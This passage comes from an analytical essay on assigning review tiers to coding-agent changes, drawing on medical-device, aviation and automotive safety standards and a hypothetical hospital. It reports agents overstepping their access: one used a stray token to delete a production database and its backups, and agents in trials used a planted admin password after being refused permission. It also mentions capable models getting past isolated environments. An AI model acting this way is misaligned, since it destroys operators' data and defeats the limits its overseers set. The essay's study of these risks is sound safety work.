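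Within that scope, the manufacturer considers what would happen if the software failed to perform as intended. If the failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety, the software poses a "high process risk", and the manufacturer should check it with effort that matches the risk to patients. Other software needs less checking. A foreseeable failure can be unlikely, as in the FDA's example of a power outage, which may be improbable on any given day but is foreseeable over the software's life.

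The FDA recommends applying this test to each function of a program according to its intended use, not to the whole program. In its spreadsheet example, a manufacturer that only types in times and temperatures from a curing process may need no checks beyond a vendor assessment, installation and configuration. If the same spreadsheet has a custom formula that calculates whether the process is performing properly, the manufacturer may have to validate the formula. By the same logic, an agent that drafts training slides and adjusts inspection thresholds would get a separate label for each function.

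Two of the FDA's examples concern tools for software developers. One records a user's clicks and turns them into test scripts. It poses a low risk because it runs in a separate test environment. Similarly, in another example, a person's check on materials lowers the risk of an automated restocking feature. The second developer tool is a debugger, which lets a programmer step through code to find faults. The programmer removes all the debugger's content before the software goes into use, and the FDA doesn't count the tool as part of production or the quality system. Neither developer tool is comparable to a coding agent with access to live systems, because the agent's output stays in the software and the agent may not have a separate environment.

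In aviation, how much scrutiny a tool gets depends on whether anyone checks its output. The standard DO-330 governs *tool qualification*, the process of establishing that a project can rely on a tool. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a paper from a joint user group of the standard's two publishers, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. A compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, typically doesn't need qualification because the project tests the resulting program.

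When a tool does need qualification, how much work that takes depends on what an error in the tool could do. A tool at the top level has to meet 76 objectives. The forum's example is a program that turns diagrams into source code for the most critical flight software, on a project where nobody reviews that code against the diagrams. Most tools are at the lowest level and have to meet 14 objectives. They check software but can't change it, so the worst they can do is miss an error.

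Severity still matters in this scheme. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US aviation regulator, explains that the severity of a function's failure determines the minimum level for its software. Tool qualification also depends on whether anyone would catch the tool's mistakes.

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, combines the same considerations slightly differently. A manufacturer first judges whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into safety-related software or fail to detect one. If so, it judges how confident it can be that other steps would prevent or catch the error. These judgments determine the tool confidence level, from 1 to 3. Tools at level 1 need no qualification, either because they can't affect safety or because later checks are very likely to catch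 their mistakes. ISO 26262 grades verification of a tool's output, whereas aviation mostly treats it as something a project either does or doesn't do. The two approaches are similar enough that DO-330 is offered for automotive use too, in a passage that LDRA quotes.

An agent that writes pump code is a tool that can introduce errors. If people or separate tools verified everything it wrote, the aviation rule would not require the hospital to qualify the agent. If nobody did, the hospital would have to qualify it, and DO-330 treats a tool as a black box only at the lowest level. At higher levels, the hospital would need evidence of how the agent's developer built it, which a customer is unlikely to get for a large language model. In another paper, the Forum for Aeronautical Software explains that tools used to build or verify a tool at the top four levels also need qualification, unless someone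 verifies their output. For a language model, that could include the software used to train it.

Verifying the output is much more realistic than qualifying the agent. The verification has to be independent of the agent, so tests that the agent wrote for its own code would not be enough.

Tool qualification also has a gap, because it covers errors that a tool puts into a product or fails to find there, but not damage the tool does to other systems. A compiler can't delete an airline's booking system, so nobody needed a rule against it. Grigorev could have verified every line of the new website and still not have protected the course platform.

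### Reach as the minimum

The pump software and the website probably count as segregated, because they run on different machines and don't need to exchange data. But an agent that can write to both creates a new path between them, so a mistake in a website task can alter the pump software. Liu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to groups of agents, assigning each group the highest tier of any agent in it.

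Applied to a session, the rule has two parts. The hazard of the code sets one tier, as in a medical classification. The agent's reach sets another, and the change gets whichever is higher:

tier of a change = the higher of (tier of the code it affects, highest tier of anything in the session's reach)

The first part is still necessary because an agent might write a new dosing routine in an isolated folder, with no access to anything hazardous, and the routine would need close review before anyone installed it in a pump.

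Suppose first that the hospital's agent has one credential that gives it access to all three systems. Every session can reach the pump software, so all forty daily changes are in the high tier and, at an hour each, take forty hours to review. Much of that time would be wasted if reviewers read only the code, because the code for the visiting-hours page won't show that the agent also overwrote a pump's configuration. Reviewers would also need to see the agent's commands, preferably before it runs the destructive ones.

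Now suppose the team creates three credentials and gives each session only one. The table keeps the earlier review times of an hour for the high tier, ten minutes for the middle tier and none for the low tier.

| Session | Changes a day | Tier with one shared credential | Review time | Tier with separate credentials | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pumps | 4 | High | 4 hours | High | 4 hours |
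| Rota | 12 | High | 12 hours | Middle | 2 hours |
| Website | 24 | High | 24 hours | Low | None |
| Total | 40 | | 40 hours | | 6 hours |

The agent and the code are the same in both cases. The team saves 34 hours a day by limiting what the agent can alter. It also gets some protection that doesn't depend on review, since an agent that makes a mistake in a website session can no longer damage the pump software.

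If the website credential can alter the shared date-handling library, a website session can affect the pumps, and all 24 website changes go back to the high tier. To avoid this, the team could let website and rota sessions read the library but not change it, and send any edits to a pump session. If two website changes a day needed such an edit, review would take eight hours instead of six. This is still far below forty hours, but a hospital whose systems share a lot of code would save much less time.

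### Finding out what is in reach

An agent may have more access than its team intended to give it. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was working on a task in a test environment when its credentials failed. The agent found another access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database and its backups, Kaya and colleagues recount. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

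The hosting company, Railway, offered tokens restricted to one project or one environment, but this token covered the customer's entire account. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, concedes that the company's design made the broadest token the easiest to create. Anyone deleting a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a program's deletion request took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data from its own backups and has since extended the delay to requests sent by programs.

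Kaya and colleagues tested how often agents use a credential they were not meant to have by restricting the agents' permissions and leaving an administrator's password in a database table. The agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly because they rarely came across it. Qwen3.5-9B used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B did so in 4 of 34. Usually the agent used it to make a change it had been refused permission to make. The researchers added this analysis after the fact. In the one task they had designed for the purpose, no agent found the password. A larger agent that searches more thoroughly might find such credentials more often, but it might also be more reluctant to use them.

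A team should therefore count any credential the agent can read as part of its reach. It can list what the session's own credential opens, add any other credentials readable from there and what they open, and repeat until the list stops growing. For PocketOS, this would have led from the test environment to the stray token, and from the token to the live database. Folder boundaries can also be an unreliable guide to reach. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports a case involving junctions, which are links that make a folder stored in one place appear inside another.

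Medical manufacturers have to show that segregation works, and a hospital could hold its credentials to the same standard. It could try to change a harmless test file in the pump system using the website credential, and record the refusal. It would have to repeat the test when someone changed the permissions, since a single new permission can restore access to the pumps.

Backups should count toward a lower tier only if the agent can't reach them, just as a safeguard lowers an IEC 62304 class only if it is outside the software. Grigorev's snapshots disappeared with the database, and PocketOS kept its backups on the volume that the agent deleted. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, runs a nightly automated test that one can be restored, and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. An independent backup could justify a lower tier for the hospital's rota. It would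 do less for the pumps, because restoring the correct software doesn't help a patient who has already received the wrong dose.

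## Is severity of harm a sufficient basis for tiers?

Severity of harm is a sound basis for deciding how closely a person should check a single change. It is not enough for a whole oversight scheme, because it leaves out how many changes an agent makes, how widely one model repeats its mistakes, and what the agent might damage while it works. The medical scale is also too narrow for most software because it covers only injuries to people.

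### Why testing can't supply the missing probability

Risk assessments usually combine how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. A manufacturer setting a class under IEC 62304 assumes that the software will fail, instead of estimating how likely that is. The best argument for copying this is that nobody can test software for long enough to show that a deadly failure is sufficiently rare.

Engineers can measure how quickly a pump's motor wears out, but software doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that its faults are present from the start, and the program fails when it receives an input that triggers one of them. The failures look random only because the inputs arrive unpredictably.

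Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculate how much testing a life-critical system would need. Suppose its chance of failing during a 10-hour mission must be one in a billion. The average time between failures is then:

10 hours ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000,000,000) = 10 billion hours

Testers would have to run one copy for about 1.14 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure, and one failure is a very weak basis for an estimate. Butler and Finelli thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. Cheap computing has changed that, and a million simulated copies would need only about 14 months. But testers would also need realistic inputs for every copy and a way to tell whether each output was right, and they would have to start again whenever someone changed the code.

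Starting again is the larger problem with a coding agent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, work out how much a clean test record is worth to someone with no other grounds for confidence:

chance of running another t hours without failure = hours already run ÷ (hours already run + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is one in two. A fix can also introduce a new fault of any size, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except to run the software for a long time afterwards. The hospital's agent makes four pump changes a day, so no version of the pump code would build up much of an operating record unless the team released changes in batches.

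The Johner Institute objects that manufacturers can at least estimate the order of magnitude of the probability of software failure from tests, field data and similar products. It notes that user errors are also hard to predict, yet nobody requires manufacturers to assume that those errors will happen. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) adds that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, and that a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

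These objections are convincing for modest failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can measure such rates, and cite British nuclear guidelines under which assessors never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reduction in risk had to come from other safety mechanisms. The case for ignoring likelihood is therefore strong for the pump but weak for the website, where the team might tolerate a bug in one change in a thousand and could count such bugs within months.

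The difficulty of measuring failure rates also doesn't prove that severity-based rules make software safe. Littlewood and Strigini describe how regulators certified airliner software on the basis of good practice and documentation because nobody could measure the rates, and they call this insufficient. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, has a similar problem. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it highly recommends statistical testing at its top safety level while stating that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

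### Autonomy and access

Two agents with the same task can pose different dangers. If one proposes an edit and waits, a person can catch its mistake. If the other edits, deploys and moves on, the mistake has longer to spread. The ARC framework from Liu and colleagues is built on this difference. Its twelve dimensions fall roughly into three groups:

- **What the agent may do:** its autonomy, the scope of its decisions, its authority to act, the systems it can enter and its control over other agents.
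- **How a mistake could spread or persist:** whether one action sets off others, how long the agent's memory lasts, how many people a failure could affect and how easily someone can undo it.
- **What could happen to data:** its sensitivity, what the agent could infer by combining it, and the routes by which it could leave.

An organisation can score most of these from the agent's settings and permissions, without predicting how a future bug might hurt someone. This is an advantage over severity when nobody knows the agent's next task.

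For coding assistants, Liu and colleagues add a checklist of 20 capabilities, four deployment models and 20 risk factors, such as leaked credentials and modes that skip permission requests. The capabilities and deployment models don't affect the score, and the risk factors seem to be used only to choose controls, as in the general framework. An agent that skips permission requests therefore reaches the high tier only if the person filling in the form accounts for this in the autonomy level or the twelve scores.

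Liu and colleagues acknowledge that those scores leave a lot of room for judgment. In their illustrative profiles, an agent that makes purchases and payments gets 1 for authority to act, the rubric's score for agents that only read or advise, even though the rubric gives 3 for full authority to execute transactions. That agent falls in the middle tier, while a system that only informs human decisions falls in the high tier because it may handle regulated data.

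ARC also has no dimension for bodily injury. On a literal reading, a dosing error that could kill one patient at a time would get the lowest score for scale of harm, "single user or small scope". An assessor who thinks of the patient might account for the danger in the reversibility score, but that dimension is about undoing the agent's actions, and an edit to the dosing code is easy to undo.

A more basic difficulty is that oversight determines autonomy. Suppose the hospital lets its agent work unsupervised on the website because little can go wrong there. Under ARC, full autonomy puts the agent in the high tier, where the suggested controls include third-party validation. Relaxing oversight would therefore require the team to tighten it again. Severity avoids this circularity because a wrong dose is just as harmful whether or not anyone was watching the agent. A team could assess severity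 first and then decide how much autonomy to allow.

Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that ARC is too restrictive. Of their seven sample profiles, four are high tier, three are middle tier and none are low tier. They reply that no number of low scores should offset a high one, which is close to the medical rule that the worst harm sets the class. They also expect stricter governance to produce better innovation in the long run, but offer little evidence.

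### The capability of the model

Several AI developers base their safeguards on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted nine developers whose policies included capability thresholds, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to deploy it.

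In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had designated Critical for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction.

Such a model could undermine a scheme based on severity. The hospital can put website work in the low tier only if a website session can't alter the pumps, and that depends on permissions that a sufficiently skilled agent might get around. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a July incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. The hospital should probably demand stronger separation, and better evidence that it works, each time it adopts a more capable model.

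But a capability threshold can't sort the hospital's forty daily changes, because the same model makes all of them. The thresholds are also meant for much larger harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic and systemic risks under Californian and EU law, and Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A model far below every threshold could still write a dosing bug that kills a patient, and might be more likely to do so than a more capable model.

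### The same rules for all work

A team could also abandon tiers and apply one strict standard to everything, much as the Johner Institute advises manufacturers to develop all their software to class C. Nobody could then put a change in the wrong tier, by accident or on purpose, and the team would spend no time arguing about which tier is right. This option is more attractive with coding agents than with human programmers, because an agent can write tests and specifications for a trivial change in minutes.

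Uniform rules make sense for automated checks, which take little effort to run on every change. Human review takes more time. If the hospital's reviewer read every change equally closely, they would be overloaded and would spend no more time on the dosing function than on the visiting-hours page. Severity is more useful for deciding how to divide reviewers' time.

### Many small losses

An IEC 62304 class depends on the worst harm one failure could cause, not on how many failures occur. Classifying this way can overlook a large total harm when an agent makes thousands of minor changes.

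| | Low tier | High tier |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a month | 50,000 | 50 |
| Chance that a change causes a loss | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Size of each loss | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected number of losses a month | 5 | 0.05 |
| Expected cost a month | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected cost per change | $2 | $1,000 |

The low tier costs twice as much in total as the high tier, though each of its changes is far less dangerous. A manager who looked only at severity would spend the whole safety budget on the high tier.

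Having people read the low-tier changes would still cost more than it saves. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour, ten minutes of reading costs about $17 and can save at most $2 on average. An hour on a high-tier change costs $100 and pays for itself if it removes more than a tenth of the risk. So severity is still the right basis for deciding where to spend reviewers' time. Volume matters for measures that cover a whole tier at once. An automated check at 50 cents a change would cost $25,000 a month in the low tier and save $50,000 if it prevented half the losses.

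The low-tier figures would also be much easier to establish. With five losses a month, the team would soon know whether its estimate was about right. In the high tier, it would expect one loss every 20 months. Even if the true loss rate were 1 in 1,000, the team would have a 37% chance of seeing no losses in that time, and might wrongly conclude that its pump code was safer than it is. Likelihood is therefore easiest to include where harms are small and frequent.

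The severity of a single failure matters as well as the expected cost. A firm that could absorb five losses of $20,000 every month might not survive one of $1 million, and few hospitals would accept a patient's death in exchange for savings on website repairs. High volume in the low tier should therefore be a reason to add checks there, but not to remove any from the high tier.

Volume matters for a single unchanging design too. Littlewood and Strigini cite the aviation requirement that a critical system have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each change a coding agent makes is also a new design, with its own chance of being wrong.

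### One model in every tier

The calculation treats each change as an independent risk, but the same model writes all of them. A fault in the model, such as an error about how a common function works, can appear in changes at every tier.

Engineers sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, so that the others can outvote one version's error. Butler and Finelli show that this protection depends heavily on the versions failing independently. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs and their failures are unrelated, two or more fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, joint failures could be vastly more common.

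Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions and a million inputs. As Butler and Finelli recount, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini give two reasons: different programmers make similar errors, and some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

Those programs had different authors, whereas a hospital that uses one coding agent has, in effect, a single author for its pump, rota and website software. Shared faults therefore seem likely to be a bigger problem for the hospital, although experiments on human-written programs can't show how much bigger. Human programmers also repeat their mistakes, but one programmer rarely writes all of an organisation's software.

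Suppose the agent mishandles the repeated hour when the clocks go back. The website shows the wrong visiting hours, the rota leaves a shift uncovered, and a pump runs a timed infusion for an extra hour. Severity ranks the three changes correctly. But the trivial bug on the website was also a warning about the lethal one in the pump, and a team that dismisses low-tier bugs will miss that warning. Whenever the agent makes a mistake on the website, someone should check the pump code for the same mistake.

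Shared faults also make the worst month worse. In the invented example, the average of five low-tier losses a month might come from 99 months with none and one month with 500, after an update to the model. That month would cost $10 million, ten times the worst single loss in the high tier. A team that assesses severity one change at a time would never calculate that total. The team could limit the damage by introducing a new model to one system at a time, starting with the least dangerous.

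### Harm before release

The medical classes are based on the harm software could do to people if it fails in use. This approach assumes that writing the software is harmless, which was reasonable when programmers worked on code that didn't control anything yet. But coding agents can do damage while they work, as Grigorev found when an agent deleted a live course platform during a website move.

Companies that build models have had trouble even earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports a pause in training and evaluation after a research model gained limited internet access. Training a model is very different from using one to maintain a rota, but in both cases a rule that applies only at release comes too late.

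OpenAI has since argued, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained by trial and reward. Ideally this would be a full safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls that an aspiration, because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes a rigorous case hard to build.

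A severity rating can cover harm during development if the team considers the worst that could happen from the start of the session, including to anything the agent can access. The severity estimate then includes access, which ARC scores separately.

### Harms other than injury

A scale of bodily injury would put the loss of Grigorev's database in the lowest class, because nobody was hurt. It would do the same with a change that emptied a company's bank account or published its customers' medical histories.

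Some proposals for AI agents use broader scales. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) divides deployments into four tiers by the likely consequences of failure, with irreversible harm at the top and significant but recoverable harm below it. Its examples of failures include a loop that makes 10,000 unintended requests to a paid service, personal data sent to an outside search provider, and one user's health data appearing in another user's session. Kang's four factors also cover some of these harms.

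Syed and colleagues assign tiers by field, which makes some medical code hard to classify. Healthcare is in the top tier and code deployment in the second, so an agent that deploys pump software belongs in both. Their severity ratings for individual failures also depend on the agent's autonomy and on how easily someone could detect the failure in time. The ratings, which they call illustrative, therefore mix severity with likelihood.

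A hospital could keep the medical scale for injuries and add a row for every other kind of harm. The thresholds below are invented, and each organisation would have to set its own.

| Kind of harm | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | None | Non-serious | Serious injury or death |
| Money | Up to $25,000 | Up to $250,000 | More than $250,000 |
| Data | Staff can restore it within hours | Staff can rebuild it with days of work | Permanent loss, or errors nobody would notice |
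| Privacy | No personal data exposed | Staff contact details exposed | Patient records exposed |
| Essential services | No effect on care | Delays, with a working substitute | Urgent care stops |

The highest result in any row sets the tier. A change to the rota that could leave intensive care short of nurses would be in the high tier, even if nobody could trace a particular injury to it. A change to the website's appointment form would also be in the high tier, because a mistake could expose patients' records.

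Tiers save less review time under the broader scale. If six of the 24 daily website changes affect the appointment form, and each now gets an hour of review, the hospital's total rises from six hours a day to twelve. With enough rows and cautious thresholds, nearly everything would end up in the high tier, and the team would again be applying the same rules to nearly all its work.

Ranking by severity also puts very different harms in the same tier. Some people will object to a scale that ranks a leaked record with a death. The threshold that Blockport reports for OpenAI's framework likewise sets 50 deaths beside $1 billion, which would be $20 million per death if read as an exchange rate. A hospital only has to decide that both harms deserve its closest attention, which doesn't require an exchange rate. But different harms call for different precautions. A backup can restore a deleted patient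 record but can't undo a leak, so the team should write down the kind of harm next to the tier.

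## How could a tier be assigned to a particular change?

A severity table ranks harms, but a team also needs a procedure for assigning a tier to a particular change. The closest worked-out example appears to be Kang's framework, Governed AI-Assisted Engineering (GAIE). A team using GAIE describes each task by four factors and applies a short list of rules. Two of the framework's three stated guarantees fail if the team follows the rules in their printed order. A team can fix this fairly simply by checking for uncertainty first, applying every rule, adding a question about the worst credible harm, and keeping the strictest result. GAIE also lets a team lower a tier after 20 clean deployments, which is far too few to show that an agent rarely fails.

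### Four factors and seven rules

| Factor | Values, most serious first | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory impact | Strategic, non-strategic | Whether the code affects a function for which a regulator requires human oversight |
| Customer proximity | Direct, indirect, internal | Whether the code directly affects systems that customers use, supports them indirectly or is purely internal |
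| Reversibility | Irreversible, partial, full | Whether staff can roll back the deployed code without harming customers |
| Data sensitivity | Personal, business, public | Whether the material the agent works from includes regulated personal data |

Kang takes the idea of a strategic function from the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI. The policy requires human participation or oversight when a bank uses AI to approve credit, new accounts, deposits, withdrawals or transfers. A bank would keep a register of such functions. Kang argues that other industries could use the same four factors with a different register. A hospital's register, for example, might list dose calculation and pump alarms.

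Data sensitivity concerns only what the agent sees while it writes the code. An agent could write a script that deletes every customer's record without seeing one, and on a literal reading the task would not count as personal.

Kang numbers the tiers from the strictest down, so Tier 1 is the high tier, Tier 2 the middle and Tier 3 the low. The team goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies:

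1. The task is strategic: high tier.
2. It directly affects customer-facing systems: middle tier.
3. It affects them indirectly and involves personal data: middle tier.
4. It affects them indirectly and is irreversible: middle tier.
5. Confidence in the four values is below a set threshold: high tier.
6. The code is linked to a strategic function in the dependency graph, a map of which pieces of software rely on which: high tier if the link is one step, middle tier if it is longer.
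7. Anything else: low tier.

Kang applies the rules to six tasks at an imaginary bank. The last column below adds the rule that settles each one.

| Task | Regulatory impact | Customer proximity | Reversibility | Data | Tier | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the threshold for approving credit | Strategic | Direct | Irreversible | Personal | High | 1 |
| Update the transfer screen in the mobile app | Non-strategic | Direct | Full | Business | Middle | 2 |
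| Add a field to internal logs | Non-strategic | Internal | Full | Public | Low | 7 |
| Restructure a money-laundering check | Strategic | Indirect | Partial | Personal | High | 1 |
| Build a new pipeline for the test environment | Non-strategic | Internal | Full | Public | Low | 7 |
| Limit how often customers' programs can send requests | Non-strategic | Direct | Full | Business | Middle | 2 |

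All six answers look sensible, but none of them depends on rules 3 to 6, or on reversibility or data sensitivity. Under the printed rules, those two factors matter only for tasks that affect customer-facing systems indirectly, because every strategic task is high, every other customer-facing task is middle, and rules 3 and 4 don't apply to internal tasks. GAIE is therefore closer to a two-factor scheme than to a four-factor one.

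### Three cases that break the guarantees

Kang states three properties of these rules and sketches a proof of each. *Monotonicity* means that raising any risk factor never lowers the tier. *Fail-safety* means that no task gets too low a tier as long as the four values are correct or the system detects that it is uncertain about them. *Totality* means that every task gets exactly one tier. Totality holds because rule 7 covers any remaining task, but monotonicity and fail-safety do not hold. The cases that follow don't come from Kang, but anyone can check them by applying the rules by hand.

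Suppose a bank's agent is changing a customer-facing screen, and the register is so out of date that nobody knows whether the code behind the screen belongs to a strategic function, so confidence is below the threshold. According to Kang's proof sketch, such a task goes in the high tier. But rule 2 puts it in the middle tier first, so the team never reaches the confidence check in rule 5. If the function turns out to be strategic, the task's tier was too low even though the system had detected the uncertainty.

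Suppose an internal tool is one step from the credit-approval software, so rule 6 puts changes to it in the high tier. If the bank then opens the tool to customers and alters nothing else, customer proximity rises from internal to direct, rule 2 applies, and the tier falls to middle. The tool has become riskier but gets less oversight, which violates monotonicity.

One of Kang's examples may have this problem. The Bank of Thailand counts approving transfers as strategic, and a transfer screen presumably sends its requests straight to the software that approves them. If so, the screen is one step from a strategic function and rule 6 would put it in the high tier, but rule 2 applies first and puts it in the middle tier. Kang gives no dependency graph for the example, so this is a guess about how the imaginary bank works.

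Both failures come from the order of the rules. Kang's argument for monotonicity relies on the rules running from the strictest tier to the least strict, but their order is high, middle, middle, middle, high, high or middle, and low.

In the third case, an agent writes an internal job that permanently deletes the personal data of former employees. Everyone is sure of the values of all four factors, and the job has no link to a strategic function. Rules 1 to 6 don't apply, so the task goes in the low tier and the job goes live without anyone's approval. But Kang describes the low tier as being for tasks whose factors all indicate low impact, and two of this task's four factors have their most serious value.

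This case contradicts the argument for fail-safety, in which the tier is supposed to match the highest-risk factor present. It doesn't violate monotonicity, because nothing has lowered the tier. Kang could reply that a purely internal task can't be irreversible, since the definition of reversibility mentions only harm to customers. That reply doesn't help much, because the use of personal data alone conflicts with the description of the low tier, and an internal job can destroy records that a customer needs a year later.

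Kang acknowledges having no data from production use and lists machine-checked proofs as future work. Attempting such a proof would probably have exposed the ordering mistake. Kang also concedes that a value can be wrong without anyone doubting it, a problem that no arrangement of the rules can fix.

### A repaired procedure

The smallest fix would be to put the rules that lead to the high tier first. This handles the first two cases, but anyone who adds a rule later has to put it in the right place. The software company Red Hat reproduces guidance from DMN, a standard for decision tables, which advises against tables that stop at the first match because their meaning depends on the order of the rules. Camunda's *Choosing the DMN hit policy* describes an alternative in which the table collects the results of all the matching rules and returns the maximum.

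European medical device law already works this way. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), if several classification rules apply to a device, the manufacturer must use the strictest. The manufacturer can therefore go through the regulation's 22 rules in any order and reach the same class. The regulation sets the device's risk class, not its software safety class, but the same principle applies.

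A repaired version of GAIE could have four steps:

1. If the team is unsure of any of the four factors, the dependencies or the worst harm, put the change in the high tier and stop.
2. Otherwise, apply all of GAIE's other rules and note the tier that each one gives.
3. Assume that the change is faulty, and look up the worst credible harm in the organisation's severity table. Include harm to anything the session can alter.
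4. Keep the strictest result.

If no one is unsure, this amounts to:

tier = highest of (tier from every rule that applies, tier for the worst credible harm)

If "indirect" in rules 3 and 4 means "at least indirect", raising a factor can make more rules apply but can't stop any from applying, so the maximum never falls. For example, the internal tool from the second case stays in the high tier when customers get access to it, because rule 6 still applies.

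GAIE leaves one detail of rule 6 open, which is the direction of the link. The hospital should count a link when the critical function relies on the changed code or on data that the code supplies. A web page that merely displays a pump's status relies on the pump software, but a fault in the page can't change the dose. (It could still mislead a nurse, which is a matter for the harm question.)

The harm question in step 3 comes from the medical schemes. The word "credible" excludes purely hypothetical harms, as "probable" does in the FDA's guidance. This step catches the job that deletes former employees' data.

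Two other proposals include no such question. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) sorts changes by how far their effects could spread through the software and how easily someone could reverse them. A person must approve a change that breaks a published interface, but restructuring code inside one component needs no human involvement. The hospital's agent did that kind of restructuring when it tidied the function that converts a dose into a pumping rate, so under this scheme its change would have needed no human involvement.

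Farrag's *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) uses the scope of the task, the maturity of the codebase and the kind of risk to choose among four levels. The dosing function would probably count as a self-contained task with functional risk in a mature codebase. That would put it at the second-lightest level, where the agent needs a plain-language specification and some targeted tests. Both proposals may suit ordinary business software, where the structure of the code is a fair guide to how serious a mistake would be, but a mistake in a pump's software can kill someone even if the change is confined to ten lines.

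### Three changes at the hospital

Of the three changes to test, the first adjusts the spacing on the visiting-hours page. The agent's credential for this session gives access only to the information pages, not the appointment form. The second change speeds up the date-handling library, which the website, the rota and the pumps' dosing software all call directly. The third is a new job that deletes the rota records of staff who left more than two years ago, and the agent can also delete the only backup.

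| Step | Visiting-hours page | Date library | Rota deletion job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the team unsure of anything? | No | No | No |
| Regulatory impact | Non-strategic | Non-strategic | Non-strategic |
| Customer proximity | Direct: middle | Direct: middle | Internal |
| Indirect, with personal data or irreversible | Adds nothing | Adds nothing | Does not apply |
| Link to a critical function | None | One step from dosing: high | None |
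| Worst credible harm | A page that is hard to read: low | A fatal overdose: high | Permanent loss of staff records: high |
| **Repaired procedure** | **Middle** | **High** | **High** |
| GAIE as printed | Middle | Middle | Low |

The date library is a realistic version of the second counterexample. Under the printed rules, the assessment stops at the website and never reaches the pump. Two of the repaired steps catch the danger independently, which helps if the dependency map is incomplete or the person assessing harm doesn't know that the pumps use the library. If nobody knew whether the pumps used it, the first repaired step would put the change in the high tier, while the printed rules would still put it in the middle tier.

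The deletion job moves up two tiers, from no review before release to the closest review, because a bug in the date comparison could delete the records of all current employees. If there were an independent backup, staff could restore the records within hours, but the job might still not qualify for the low tier because a ward could be short of nurses in the meantime.

The middle tier seems excessive for a spacing change. The change lands there because rule 2 applies equally to everything customers use. A bank may want that because its regulator cares about customers. At the hospital, six of the 24 daily website changes affect the appointment form and go in the high tier. If the other 18 each got ten minutes in the middle tier, that would add three hours of review a day, mostly of pages that can't hurt anyone. The hospital could limit rule 2 to pages that handle information about a particular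 patient. The visiting-hours page would then return to the low tier, and the harm question would remain as a safeguard in case someone misjudged a page.

The first step could also send too much work to the high tier. Suppose the team is sure of everything about a website change except whether staff can fully reverse it. If the answer wouldn't change the tier, an hour of review is wasted. To avoid this, the step could instead give every doubtful factor its most serious value and then apply the rules. Since raising a factor can't lower the tier, the doubt can't make the tier too low. This works only when people know which factors they are unsure of. If they don't understand the code at all, the change belongs in the high tier.

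Kang recommends first running the classification alongside existing practice, comparing its results with human judgment and adjusting the confidence threshold before relying on it. The hospital should do the same with the repaired procedure. A few weeks of ordinary changes would show how many fall into each tier, and any disagreements between the procedure and human reviewers would be worth investigating, whichever was right.

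### A related system in production

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a layered system that Meta has used on a large scale to decide whether a code change can go live without human review. An AI-written change has to pass three layers. The first applies fixed exclusions, for instance for code that falls under US financial-reporting law. The second uses a machine-learned score for how likely the change is to cause a problem, chiefly a production incident. In the third, a language model checks the code for signs of risk. A change that fails any layer goes to a person, so RADAR applies the strictest-result principle with two tiers.

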